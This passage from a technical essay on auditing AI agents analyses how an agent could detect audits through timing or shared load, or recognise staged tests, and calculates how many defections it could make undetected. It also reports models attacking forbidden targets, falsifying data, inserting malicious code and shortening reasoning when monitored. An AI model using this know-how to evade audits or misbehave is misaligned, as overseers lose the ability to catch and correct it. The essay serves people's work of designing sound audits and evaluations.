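The simplest fix is for the overseers to draw the episodes to audit only after the agent has acted. *D* is then 0, and the agent is back to the five defections it could make by guessing.

Election auditors face the same problem. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, advise officials to generate the random seed only after all results are committed and can't be changed. Otherwise, a cheat could work out which precincts wouldn't be audited and alter their results. Waiting also lets officials publish the seed. In Orange County, California, members of the public help produce a 20-digit seed by rolling ten-sided dice. Observers can use it to reproduce the sample of ballots, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. An AI company could do the same to show outsiders that it hadn't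 picked the episodes that made its agent look best.

An AI agent has to be unable to change the record of an act once it has acted. If it can edit its own logs, it may still hide a defection after it learns that an audit has begun. A similar problem can arise when an episode includes several consequential acts. If an agent sends ten emails in one episode and the overseers make the draw after the first, the agent may learn of the audit before it sends the second. The overseers can wait for the episode to end before making the draw, or make a separate draw for each act.

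After-the-fact audits also let overseers base an episode's chance of being audited on what the agent did in it. Ameur and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased as long as the overseers know the audit probability for every episode, keep it above some minimum, and weight the results accordingly. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 daily episodes include a payment. The company could audit 20 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest, for a total of about 20 audits a day. A defection found in a payment episode would count as five, and any other as 100. An agent that needs five fraudulent payments would have a 33 per cent chance of escaping audit in all five episodes, compared with 90 per cent if the same number of audits were spread evenly. If it could do the same harm without payments, its chance would rise to 95 per cent, so the company has to be right about which acts are dangerous.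 In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the best choice of audit rates reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 7 per cent compared with a uniform rate, so the main benefit of varying the rates is a better chance of catching particular acts.

An audit after an action cannot prevent it. Data & Society (2026), which studied the use of AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, warns that small mistakes can spread quickly because agents work fast and across many systems. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, and that faster reviews could eventually allow checks before the agents act. A company that checks only a sample of actions in advance has to keep secret which ones it will check, which is unnecessary if it checks every action or checks only afterwards.

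### When the audit cannot wait

*Blindfold* names three situations in which the overseers need the draw before the act, even if they only want an estimate:

- Nobody can faithfully replay the episode. A rerun the next day would be a different episode, so the audit needs a shadow copy that runs alongside the original.
- The evidence does not last. Privacy rules may forbid the company to store what the auditors would need to read, or the act may change the very data against which they would have to judge it.
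- The system asks a user for permission, and the audit concerns that request. The system has to know whether it is auditing before it asks.

Some of these cases are avoidable. If the act would overwrite a file, the company can save a copy of the file in every episode and make the draw later, since storage costs far less than auditors' time. This doesn't help if the company isn't allowed to store the data at all.

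An audit that has to block harmful acts must also happen before the agent carries them out. The agent will notice when the system blocks it, and the overseers then measure how often it attempts to defect instead of how often it succeeds.

### Silent audits

A silent audit runs before the act but changes nothing the agent can observe. If it is truly silent, *D* is again 0. In simulations of 4,000 episodes each, resampled from the results for gpt-4.1-mini, the published limit was above the true rate for unaudited episodes in 99.3 per cent of runs with a silent audit, but in only 0.7 per cent of runs with a visible notice.

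The difficulty is hiding the audit from the agent. The extra check in the researchers' monitor left the replies unchanged, but its timing still revealed which episodes were audited. The researchers tried delaying every response to the same ceiling, chosen to give the check time to finish. In 1,000 pairs no response exceeded the ceiling, which suggested a *D* of at most 0.044. But the check took longer when the agent had read more material. With enough material, every audited run exceeded the ceiling and no unaudited run did, and *D* rose to at least 0.91. A sound ceiling therefore has to grow with the amount the agent reads, and the system has to cap that amount.

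The paper recommends counting every episode that exceeds the ceiling as a defection. If overseers left these episodes out, an agent could cause a delay whenever it planned to defect, and those episodes would drop out of the estimate. When they are counted as defections, causing delays can only make the agent look worse.

A less delicate approach is to run the extra check in every episode and discard the results from episodes the draw did not select. The check then takes the same time whether or not the episode is audited. This uses more computing, but human auditors still read only the selected results. It would also address the leak through shared load, which persists even if each audit is undetectable on its own. Without this change, if every agent could read the total load exactly, *D* at a 20 per cent audit rate would be 0.80 for two simultaneous episodes and still 0.22 for twenty.

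For permission requests, overseers can use the decoys mentioned earlier, audit-like prompts that appear equally often with and without an audit. The published limit held in every simulation with decoys, but in 7 per cent of simulations when the same prompt appeared only in audited episodes. The model also attempted fewer harmful steps with decoys, because it saw the prompt more often. But the estimate applies only while the company keeps showing the prompts at the same rate, and nobody has measured how much they would annoy users.

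Testing alone cannot show that an audit is silent. If one statistical classifier fails to distinguish audited from unaudited episodes, a better one might still succeed. Paired runs give an upper limit on *D* only for the behaviour they include, and the agent may behave in a way the testers did not try.

### A fresh draw for each call

If an audit must run before the act and its timing is too hard to hide, the overseers can decide at random whether to audit each monitored tool call. If they instead decide once for the whole episode, an agent can make harmless calls, observe how the system responds, and work out whether the episode is audited before it does anything serious. Separate random decisions prevent this because the responses to earlier calls don't help the agent predict whether a harmful call will be audited. The agent can still learn this from the response to the harmful call, but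 only after making it.

In the paper's simulation, a scripted agent that read the timing tried to defect in 48 per cent of episodes, against a published limit of 12 per cent. With fresh draws, the limit held even when the agent made 100,000 harmless calls first.

The drawback is that the audits now measure the share of calls that are defections, and the agent controls the number of calls. Suppose every episode has one call, and in 30 per cent of episodes that call is a defection. If the agent adds 99 harmless calls to each of those episodes, the share falls from 30 per cent to just under 1 per cent. Overseers who assumed five calls per episode would conclude that the agent defects in about 5 per cent of episodes.

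They can avoid this by counting the calls. Episodes in this example average 30.7 calls, and multiplying that by the share of calls that are defections gives 30 per cent again. Extra harmless calls don't change the result, because they raise the average and lower the share in the same proportion. The result is too high if an episode contains several defecting calls, because each one counts. The researchers estimate that in their live run it would have been at least 1.7 times the true rate, so 21.7 per cent would have appeared as 36.6 per cent or more. Auditors may also find a defection harder to recognise if they examine only one call from a longer plan.

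If some leakage remains, overseers can add (1 − *a*)*D* to their published limit. They need a value of *D* that the design guarantees, and none of the configurations Zhu and colleagues ran provided one. Their closest attempt, which rounded timestamps to the nearest second, suggested a *D* of at most 0.063 for a single observation. At a 20 per cent audit rate, this adds about 5 percentage points to the limit, which is tolerable if the agent defects in a fifth of episodes but makes the limit almost uninformative if it defects in one in a thousand.

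## How well current models tell evaluation from deployment

Overseers can repair a leak in an audit system, but an agent may also recognise a staged test from its content. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness and have begun to measure it in current language models. They usually show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from deployment, meaning ordinary use.

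### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models tell evaluation from deployment in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and builds on the method.

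The study, from the research programme LASR Labs and the government-run UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers 12 models and 746 transcripts. Of the transcripts, 413 come from evaluations, ranging from exam questions to staged scenarios. The other 333 represent real use and are mostly public records of chats and coding sessions.

After each transcript, the model answers up to five binary questions, such as whether the likely motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure the model's performance. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation, and Li and colleagues compute the AUROC from these scores.

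| Developer | AUROC, in order of release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76; Sonnet 4.6: 0.88; Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78; GPT-5.1: 0.80; GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76; Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview: 0.87 |
| Four developers of open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

For each of the three large companies, the newest model scores highest, although Anthropic's improvement partly comes from comparing a small model with larger ones. All 12 models came out by March 2026, so the table doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5 models.

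### Choosing the questions and allowing for the writer

A badly chosen question can make a model look less aware than it is. Needham and colleagues picked five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and asked every model the same five. Li and colleagues started from 20 questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the best one. This raised the AUROC by up to 0.08 for three of the six models they compared in detail and did not raise it for the other three. In a smaller check on transcripts held back from the selection, Opus 4.6 still reached 0.90, so its result is not just an artifact of choosing the best combination.

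Scores also need correcting for which model wrote the transcript. Li and colleagues had six models judge how closely coding sessions resembled real use. The sessions were all real, and each of the six models had written some of them. The writer's identity should have explained none of the variance in scores, but it explained 11.25 per cent. Every judge rated the sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. This was mainly a matter of style, since the differences shrank and the order of the writers reversed when the judges answered the same opening requests themselves.

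An agent deciding whether to defect reads its own work in both tests and real use, so a pool of real transcripts by other models doesn't measure how well it can tell the two apart. It would be best to use only real transcripts from the judge's own model family, but there are often too few. Li and colleagues therefore group the real transcripts by writer and type, standardise the scores within each group, and rescale them to match the judge's own family. The corrected score gives 90 per cent of the weight to the original score and 10 per cent to the rescaled one, because some groups are too small to justify giving the rescaled score more.

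This correction, which the table's figures don't include, raises the AUROC by another 0.03 to 0.07 and would put Opus 4.6 between 0.92 and 0.96. Part of the gain may come from breaking ties. Scores take only five or six values, so a real transcript and an evaluation often get the same score, and the correction changes only the real transcript's score. When it lowers that score, a tie that counted as half a success in the AUROC becomes a full one. The corrected results are closer to those from the judge's own family, but the uncorrected ones are safer to rely on.

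### What the results mean for the thresholds

These signals are dangerous if scores are normally distributed, as assumed earlier. With a 2 per cent audit rate and 90 per cent survival, an agent with an AUROC of 0.89 could complete about 285 defections in 2,000 episodes, and one with 0.76 could complete about 70. An agent that guesses could complete five. To complete 1,000 defections in 20,000 episodes, an agent needs an AUROC of 0.902, and Opus 4.6 falls just short of that unless the correction is applied.

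But the actual scores are not normally distributed, and the study does not report the most important figure, which is how many deployment transcripts a model recognises when it mistakes almost no evaluations for deployment. The study's pipeline can also report accuracy at a chosen cut-off, but accuracy combines the two kinds of error.

A sample of 413 evaluation transcripts is also too small to show that a model reaches the separation ratio *R* of 194 that 1,000 defections require. If a model misread none of them, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that its misread rate *m* is below about 0.7 per cent. Even if it also recognised every real transcript, this would show only that *R* is at least 138. Showing an *R* of 194 would take 580 evaluation transcripts without an error, or more than 1,100 if the model recognised only half of the real ones. The 413 transcripts also come from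 just 29 benchmarks, and a model that misreads one item in a benchmark may well misread others, so they provide less evidence than 413 independent trials would.

The study's average answers for 13 of the benchmarks give partial information about *m*. The strictest rule Opus 4.6 could use would be to treat an episode as real only if all four questions pointed to deployment. In 11 of the 13 benchmarks, at least one question pointed to an evaluation in every transcript, so Opus would have misread none of them under this rule. It would have misread at most 10 per cent of the transcripts in another benchmark and at most 4 per cent in the last, which consists of staged scenarios built with Anthropic's auditing tool Petri.

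The recognition rate *u* under the same rule is unknown but probably far below 100 per cent. When the six models judged one another's real coding sessions using two questions, the average score was about 0.5, so they can have answered "deployment" to both questions in at most about half of the sessions.

So the models seem to err mostly by mistaking real work for a test. For an agent that wants to defect, this is less harmful than the opposite error, because it misses a chance to defect but doesn't risk defecting under audit. If Opus recognised only 30 per cent of real episodes and misread none of the 413 evaluations, its *R* would be at least 41, which is enough for about 210 defections. A model that misread many evaluations could have the same AUROC but a much lower *R*.

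The results by benchmark also show that *m* depends on which tests the overseers use. If Opus did misread 4 per cent of the Petri scenarios, its *R* against such tests could not exceed 25, however well it recognised real work. GPT-5.4 had more trouble with the Petri scenarios and may have misread up to 10 per cent, which would limit its *R* to 10. An agent will hardly ever mistake a multiple-choice exam question for real use, so adding more of these questions does little to help overseers catch a careful agent.

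Small samples are also likely to miss signs that appear rarely but show with certainty that an episode is real. These signs are the main danger when all the testing happens before release. If one real episode in 1,000 contained such a sign, there would be a 72 per cent chance that none of the 333 deployment transcripts contained it.

### Staged tests and real episodes picked for audit

All these figures measure how well models distinguish staged tests from real use. They apply to upfront testing and to staged tests mixed into use, but not to random audits of real episodes, because an episode's content cannot reveal whether it will be audited. A model with a perfect score on this benchmark might still be unable to predict which real episodes the overseers will pick. Any clue would have to come from leaks such as timing, which a transcript doesn't show.

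Even for staged tests, these measurements only loosely match an overseer's situation. Li and colleagues caution that their public records are unlikely to resemble any one company's real traffic. Some of the "deployment" transcripts are prompts that people wrote to provoke a model into misbehaving, which a model could reasonably take for tests. An overseer would need to repeat the measurement with the company's own tests and records.

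The task also differs from the one an agent faces. The model reads a whole transcript, including what happened after the important decision, while an agent has to judge partway through whether it is being evaluated. But an agent can investigate, unlike a model reading a transcript. For example, it can open a file or query a server to see whether a company in the scenario has a plausible history.

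In one transcript, a model must build a spreadsheet for a business task, and a note says that the final message will be graded. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of an evaluation. GPT-5.4 wrongly judged that the task was real, because real work also includes reviews. However, an agent that took every mention of grading for a test would give up many safe opportunities.

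Li and colleagues regard their method as giving an upper bound on how well a model can tell evaluation from deployment, since a model that cannot tell them apart when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have tested. An agent that planned to exploit its awareness would have a reason to give wrong answers, which would make the result too low. For an overseer this is the method's main weakness, because such agents matter most and the method is least reliable for them.

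### Awareness that models voice

A model that can distinguish evaluation from deployment when asked may not do so unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse this ability and the tendency to use it separately, in simulated research work at an AI company.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can count how often it mentions a test unprompted. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this in August 2026 for six open-weight models on prompts from an honesty benchmark, using another model to grade each output for signs of awareness. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared a test of whether models respect warnings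 with similar situations in real coding work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes results from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception.

| Models | Setting | Share of runs that voice awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open-weight models | Honesty benchmark | 0.2% to 6.1%, mostly weak or ambiguous | Heidari and colleagues |
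| Six OpenAI models | Test of respecting warnings | 57.0% to 83.7% | Infobae |
| The same six models | Comparable real use | 4.6% to 23.5% | Infobae |
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's deception tests | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | Apollo's deception tests | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | Apollo's deception tests | 50.6% | OpenAI |

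The rates depend heavily on the setting. When OpenAI had Astra redo past internal coding tasks with simulated tools, its output expressed awareness of being evaluated in only 9.6 per cent of runs. The rates for the open-weight models may also be low partly because the grading model was told to choose the lower grade when in doubt.

The OpenAI study covers both tests and real use, so its rates can be used to calculate a separation ratio. If an agent defected whenever its reasoning did not mention a test, its *u* would be between 76.5 and 95.4 per cent and its *m* between 16.3 and 43.0 per cent, depending on the model. Its *R* would therefore lie between 1.8 and 5.9. At a 2 per cent audit rate and 90 per cent survival, that allows between 9 and 30 defections. Voiced suspicion alone would thus be a fairly weak guide for an agent, mainly because the models so often do not mention a test when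 they are in one.

Evaluation awareness seems to be rising with each generation of models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than earlier models. The blogger thezvi, reviewing Google's safety report, writes that it is also much higher in Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Argon*). The same blogger quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of it than GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). The measures do not always agree. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of another Anthropic model, notes that the model voiced awareness more than its recent predecessors, while results from Petri suggested the opposite.

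### What silence can hide

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Heidari and colleagues looked for this in six models' activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations to get a direction along which they could score other prompts. At each model's best layer, the score separated real chats from honesty-test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, although at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs expressed no awareness of being tested.

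The internal score also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to say it was being evaluated. Its correlation with such statements stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and was usually no stronger than the correlation for a random direction. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model that doesn't mention being evaluated has failed to recognize the evaluation.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of awareness of being tested, which it did not always voice, and that Sonnet 5's activations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor could, and that it sometimes shortened this reasoning when told that a monitor would read it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates awareness because some reasoning never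 appears in the text.

However, measurements based on activations can also overstate awareness, because a model does not necessarily use every distinction that researchers can extract from its activations. Real chats differ from benchmark prompts in topic, style and length, and almost any model will represent those differences somewhere. Heidari and colleagues reduced this problem by building their direction from matched pairs, but they still tested it on prompts that differ in all of these ways.

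### Raising and suppressing awareness inside a model

Researchers can test whether awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness and watching what the model does. In a technique called steering, they add a direction like the one above to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model works. Heidari and colleagues steered four open-weight models towards "evaluation". In the three that gave clear results, the average grade for voiced awareness rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the grade, because it was already close to zero.

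That experiment measured only what the models wrote about tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. This made it worse at distinguishing evaluation from deployment and changed its behaviour on three other tasks. Steering in random directions of the same size had none of these effects, so the changes were not just the result of disturbing the model. However, the original steering also made the model slightly less accurate on general tasks.

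Results from large commercial models are more modest. When Anthropic suppressed awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in *EvalDetectBench*, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Even with awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without steering. Anthropic thinks awareness has so far had only modest effects on Sonnet 5's behaviour.

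These results are reassuring about average behaviour. Like the exploited gap, though, they measure only how much a model changes its behaviour, which may be less than it could.

Experiments that suppress a model's suspicion of a test are weaker evidence about an agent that defects only when it is confident. Removing such an agent's suspicion may leave it unsure, and it behaves well when unsure. To make it defect, researchers would have to convince it that nobody will audit the episode. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) suggests that this difference matters. The researchers trained a model to print a marker when it recognised an evaluation, instead of saying so in words. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker almost to zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because overseers can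 also test a deployed model. Steering the model's activations was less effective than the best instruction of either kind, so a failed attempt at suppression may reflect the technique more than the model.

Different kinds of evaluation awareness also have opposite effects. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied how the open-weight model Qwen3-32B responded to requests from a safety benchmark. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it stated in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it stated that the user was testing its boundaries. To check that this reasoning caused the behaviour, they inserted similar passages into runs that had none, and 10 of the 11 passages moved compliance in the predicted direction. A technique that halves voiced awareness overall could therefore leave the safety-related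 kind unchanged, and an overseer would wrongly conclude that the test had become more realistic.

### Whether awareness changes conduct

Several studies have found that recognising a test has little effect on how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues' finding that when a model says it is being tested, this awareness has a limited effect on its behaviour. It also cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models changed how often they complied by more than one percentage point when they had reason to behave differently under observation. But other studies have found larger effects, and one percentage point is not small for an agent that needs only 20 defections.

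Awareness of being tested can make models behave worse. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, all six OpenAI models respected warnings less often in the test than in comparable real work, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, so the test made them look less safe than they were. The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered most. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.8 per cent for runs in which it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests and the real cases matched only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

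Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and planted a second, forbidden target in the surrounding system. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs.

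The objection is fair, but the figure does not show that Astra noticed the trap. According to OpenAI, most of Astra's reasoning about grading concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built, yet attacked it more often than not. On this evidence, voicing suspicion of the trap did not reliably stop a model from falling into it. But Astra may have recognised the trap without saying so, and OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets and is weak evidence about other tasks.

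In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra received 57 per cent fewer. Voiced awareness is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's advantage, but unvoiced awareness still could, because a model may be aware of a test without saying so.

Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. In one, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way, because it had only three days for testing and Astra's outputs expressed awareness of being tested in up to half of the samples. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that had already declined to assess an earlier frontier model because that model's outputs expressed such awareness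 so often. An overseer in this position learns that the test needs replacing, but learns little about the agent.

UK AISI faced the reverse problem, a model that misbehaved when it may have known it was being tested. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra tried to slip malicious code into outside software projects. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The results are much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the environment is simulated.

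UK AISI does not know whether that is true and is running further experiments. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted outside their instructions. Such a model would do harm when it mistook real use for a test, whereas the agent that evades audits defects only when it is confident of being unaudited. Mistaking real use for a test is also the error that the models in *EvalDetectBench* seem to make most often. Random audits of real episodes would catch such a model at the ordinary rate, because its mistake does not help it tell which episodes will be audited.

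## Tests rebuilt from real use, and situations that cannot be staged

Current models often mistake real work for a test, but they seldom mistake a test for real work, which is the error that gets an evasive agent caught. Overseers can therefore lower the separation ratio *R* by building tests that the agent takes for real use. In 2026 researchers tried two ways of doing this, replaying real users' conversations and making invented scenarios more convincing.

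### Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI can rehearse a release using conversations that people had with an earlier model. The June 2026 paper gives five steps:

1. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic, and keep each conversation up to that message.
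2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grading models with fixed instructions count how often each known kind occurs. The count is the forecast for real use.
5. After the release, the same graders examine real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study covers four releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed. It compares the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of forbidden content across three changes of model, making 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in seven. Three of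 the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they recorded no failures by any model and so could not show a change. Over all 27 cases, the replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

The replay was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 categories after the model's release but before they looked at the real figures. Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Among the categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in eight of 11. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate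 was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mostly on differences between their replay software and the live system, which engineers can fix.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

The researchers also compared how GPT-5.2 responded to real traffic, replayed traffic and ordinary tests.

| | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls it an evaluation when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
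| Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| Reasoning considers how overseers will judge the work | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

Suppose an agent defected whenever it judged an episode to be real. It would correctly identify 94.6 per cent of real conversations and mistake at most 1.1 per cent of ordinary tests for real ones, so its *R* would be at least 85. If ordinary tests made up 2 per cent of its episodes, it could complete about 440 defections with a 90 per cent chance of survival. If the tests were replayed conversations instead, it would mistake 94.9 per cent of them for real ones. Its *R* would then be almost exactly 1, so this rule would give it no advantage, and it could complete only five defections under the same conditions.

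The result is weaker evidence about an agent that waits for rare signs of real use. If one real conversation in 1,000 contained proof that it was real, the percentages in the first row would change by at most a tenth of a point. The experiment also left out a likely clue, because GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In tests before a real release, an older model would have written the earlier replies, whereas after the release the agent would find its own. If it can recognise its own writing, it would often have a strong sign that a conversation is real. Overseers could remove this clue by replaying only opening messages, or by having the new model rewrite every earlier reply, although the user's later messages might then no longer fit.

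A replay also covers only what happened in the sample. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10 per cent. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting the estimate afterwards, but this would not help with dangers that arise only from new tools or uses. OpenAI therefore considers ordinary tests better for rare but severe risks.

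### Replaying work with tools

Agents that use tools are harder to replay because each step depends on files and servers outside the conversation. Overseers can seldom rebuild all of these exactly. If they instead let the unreleased model act on the live systems, the test could cause the harm they want to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. The judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs when the simulator had none of these aids, and in 49.5 per cent when it had all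 of them, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

If the judge's choices reflect a single underlying score, 49.5 per cent corresponds to an AUROC of 0.505. The earlier signal with a rare but certain sign had the same AUROC and allowed about 9,800 safe defections in a million episodes. A win rate close to half therefore cannot rule out such a sign in the simulated sessions, though they may well contain none.

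### Making invented tests more realistic

Outside evaluators rarely have a company's private records, but they can replay public conversations or invent scenarios and try to make them convincing. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.4 when replaying public conversations, compared with 1.75 for recent private ones.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, improve scenarios made with Petri, in which one model plays both the user and the tools for the model under test. Their main technique, critique refinement, uses more compute on each step. The simulating model drafts four versions of its next action. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the simulating model revises it, and they do this twice. The copy then compares the revised drafts in pairs, and the one it judges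 most like real use goes into the test.

The researchers measure realism by showing the model under test two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it ranks the test higher. The last column below converts these rates into the number of defections an agent could complete in 2,000 episodes, assuming normally distributed scores as before, a 2 per cent audit rate and 90 per cent survival.

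| Model under test | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Defections possible, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 320, then 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 1,100, then 470 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 1,400, then 540 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 200, then 80 |

These are large reductions, but all four models remain far above the five defections an agent can complete by guessing. The conversion is rough, because the win rates come from comparisons with only 20 real conversations, and the study does not report how the models behave at strict cut-offs.

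For coding tasks, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the model inside real coding-agent software, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools matched real work. This raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Adding a version of critique refinement raised GPT-5.5 to 9 per cent. Unusual temptations in the tests could explain some of the remaining gap. To check, the researchers started tests from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each test with the original session. Neither technique on its own brought Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20 per cent, so the simulated surroundings reveal the test even when the task is genuine.

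Revising the scenarios to be more realistic also made them drift from their intended subject. The drift was largest with GPT-5.5, whose tests fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale of how well they kept to the subject. When the researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer tests instead, they found more misbehaviour, but in less realistic scenarios. The method also lets a copy of the model under test help choose the test. The researchers saw no sign that any model abused this, but an agent with a private way of recognising real use would have no reason to mention it in its criticism.

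### What a situation would have cost to stage

Vojta Kovařík (the first author of the coding-assistant paper) and a co-author argue in their 2026 post *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* that a capable agent does not need to find flaws in a test. The agent can estimate what its present situation would have cost to stage, and conclude that the situation is real if no likely evaluator would have paid that much.

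Kovařík and his co-author consider an agent that can do serious harm, has aims its overseers would reject, plans ahead, and knows roughly how companies test and use AI. They argue that if such an agent existed, passing every test before release would be no evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity. They do not claim that such an agent is likely.

Some situations are easy to stage. Anyone can claim to control a nuclear arsenal and ask an agent whether to use it to make the agent ruler of the world, so the agent should assume it is being tested. A spying operation with unrestricted internet access is much harder to stage, because the agent could check any detail it liked, and the evaluators would have to keep every detail consistent with the others and with everything the agent already knew. Even a false date would be hard to maintain, since some websites publish what amounts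 to a cryptographically signed record of the time.

To see how this fits the threshold formula, suppose overseers have $1 million to spend on testing one kind of opportunity, the agent will meet one real opportunity of that kind, and it needs to defect only once.

| Cost of staging one test | Tests the budget buys | Chance that such an episode is a test | *R* needed for 90% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
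| $100 | 10,000 | 99.99% | 90,000 |
| $100,000 | 10 | 91% | 90 |
| $10 million | 0 | 0% | None |

Overseers are well protected when temptations are cheap to stage, because tests then outnumber real opportunities so heavily that the agent would need an extraordinary signal to defect safely. In the last row, the agent needs no further signal because it can infer from the price alone that nobody staged the situation. It doesn't have to know the exact budget, only that $10 million exceeds it.

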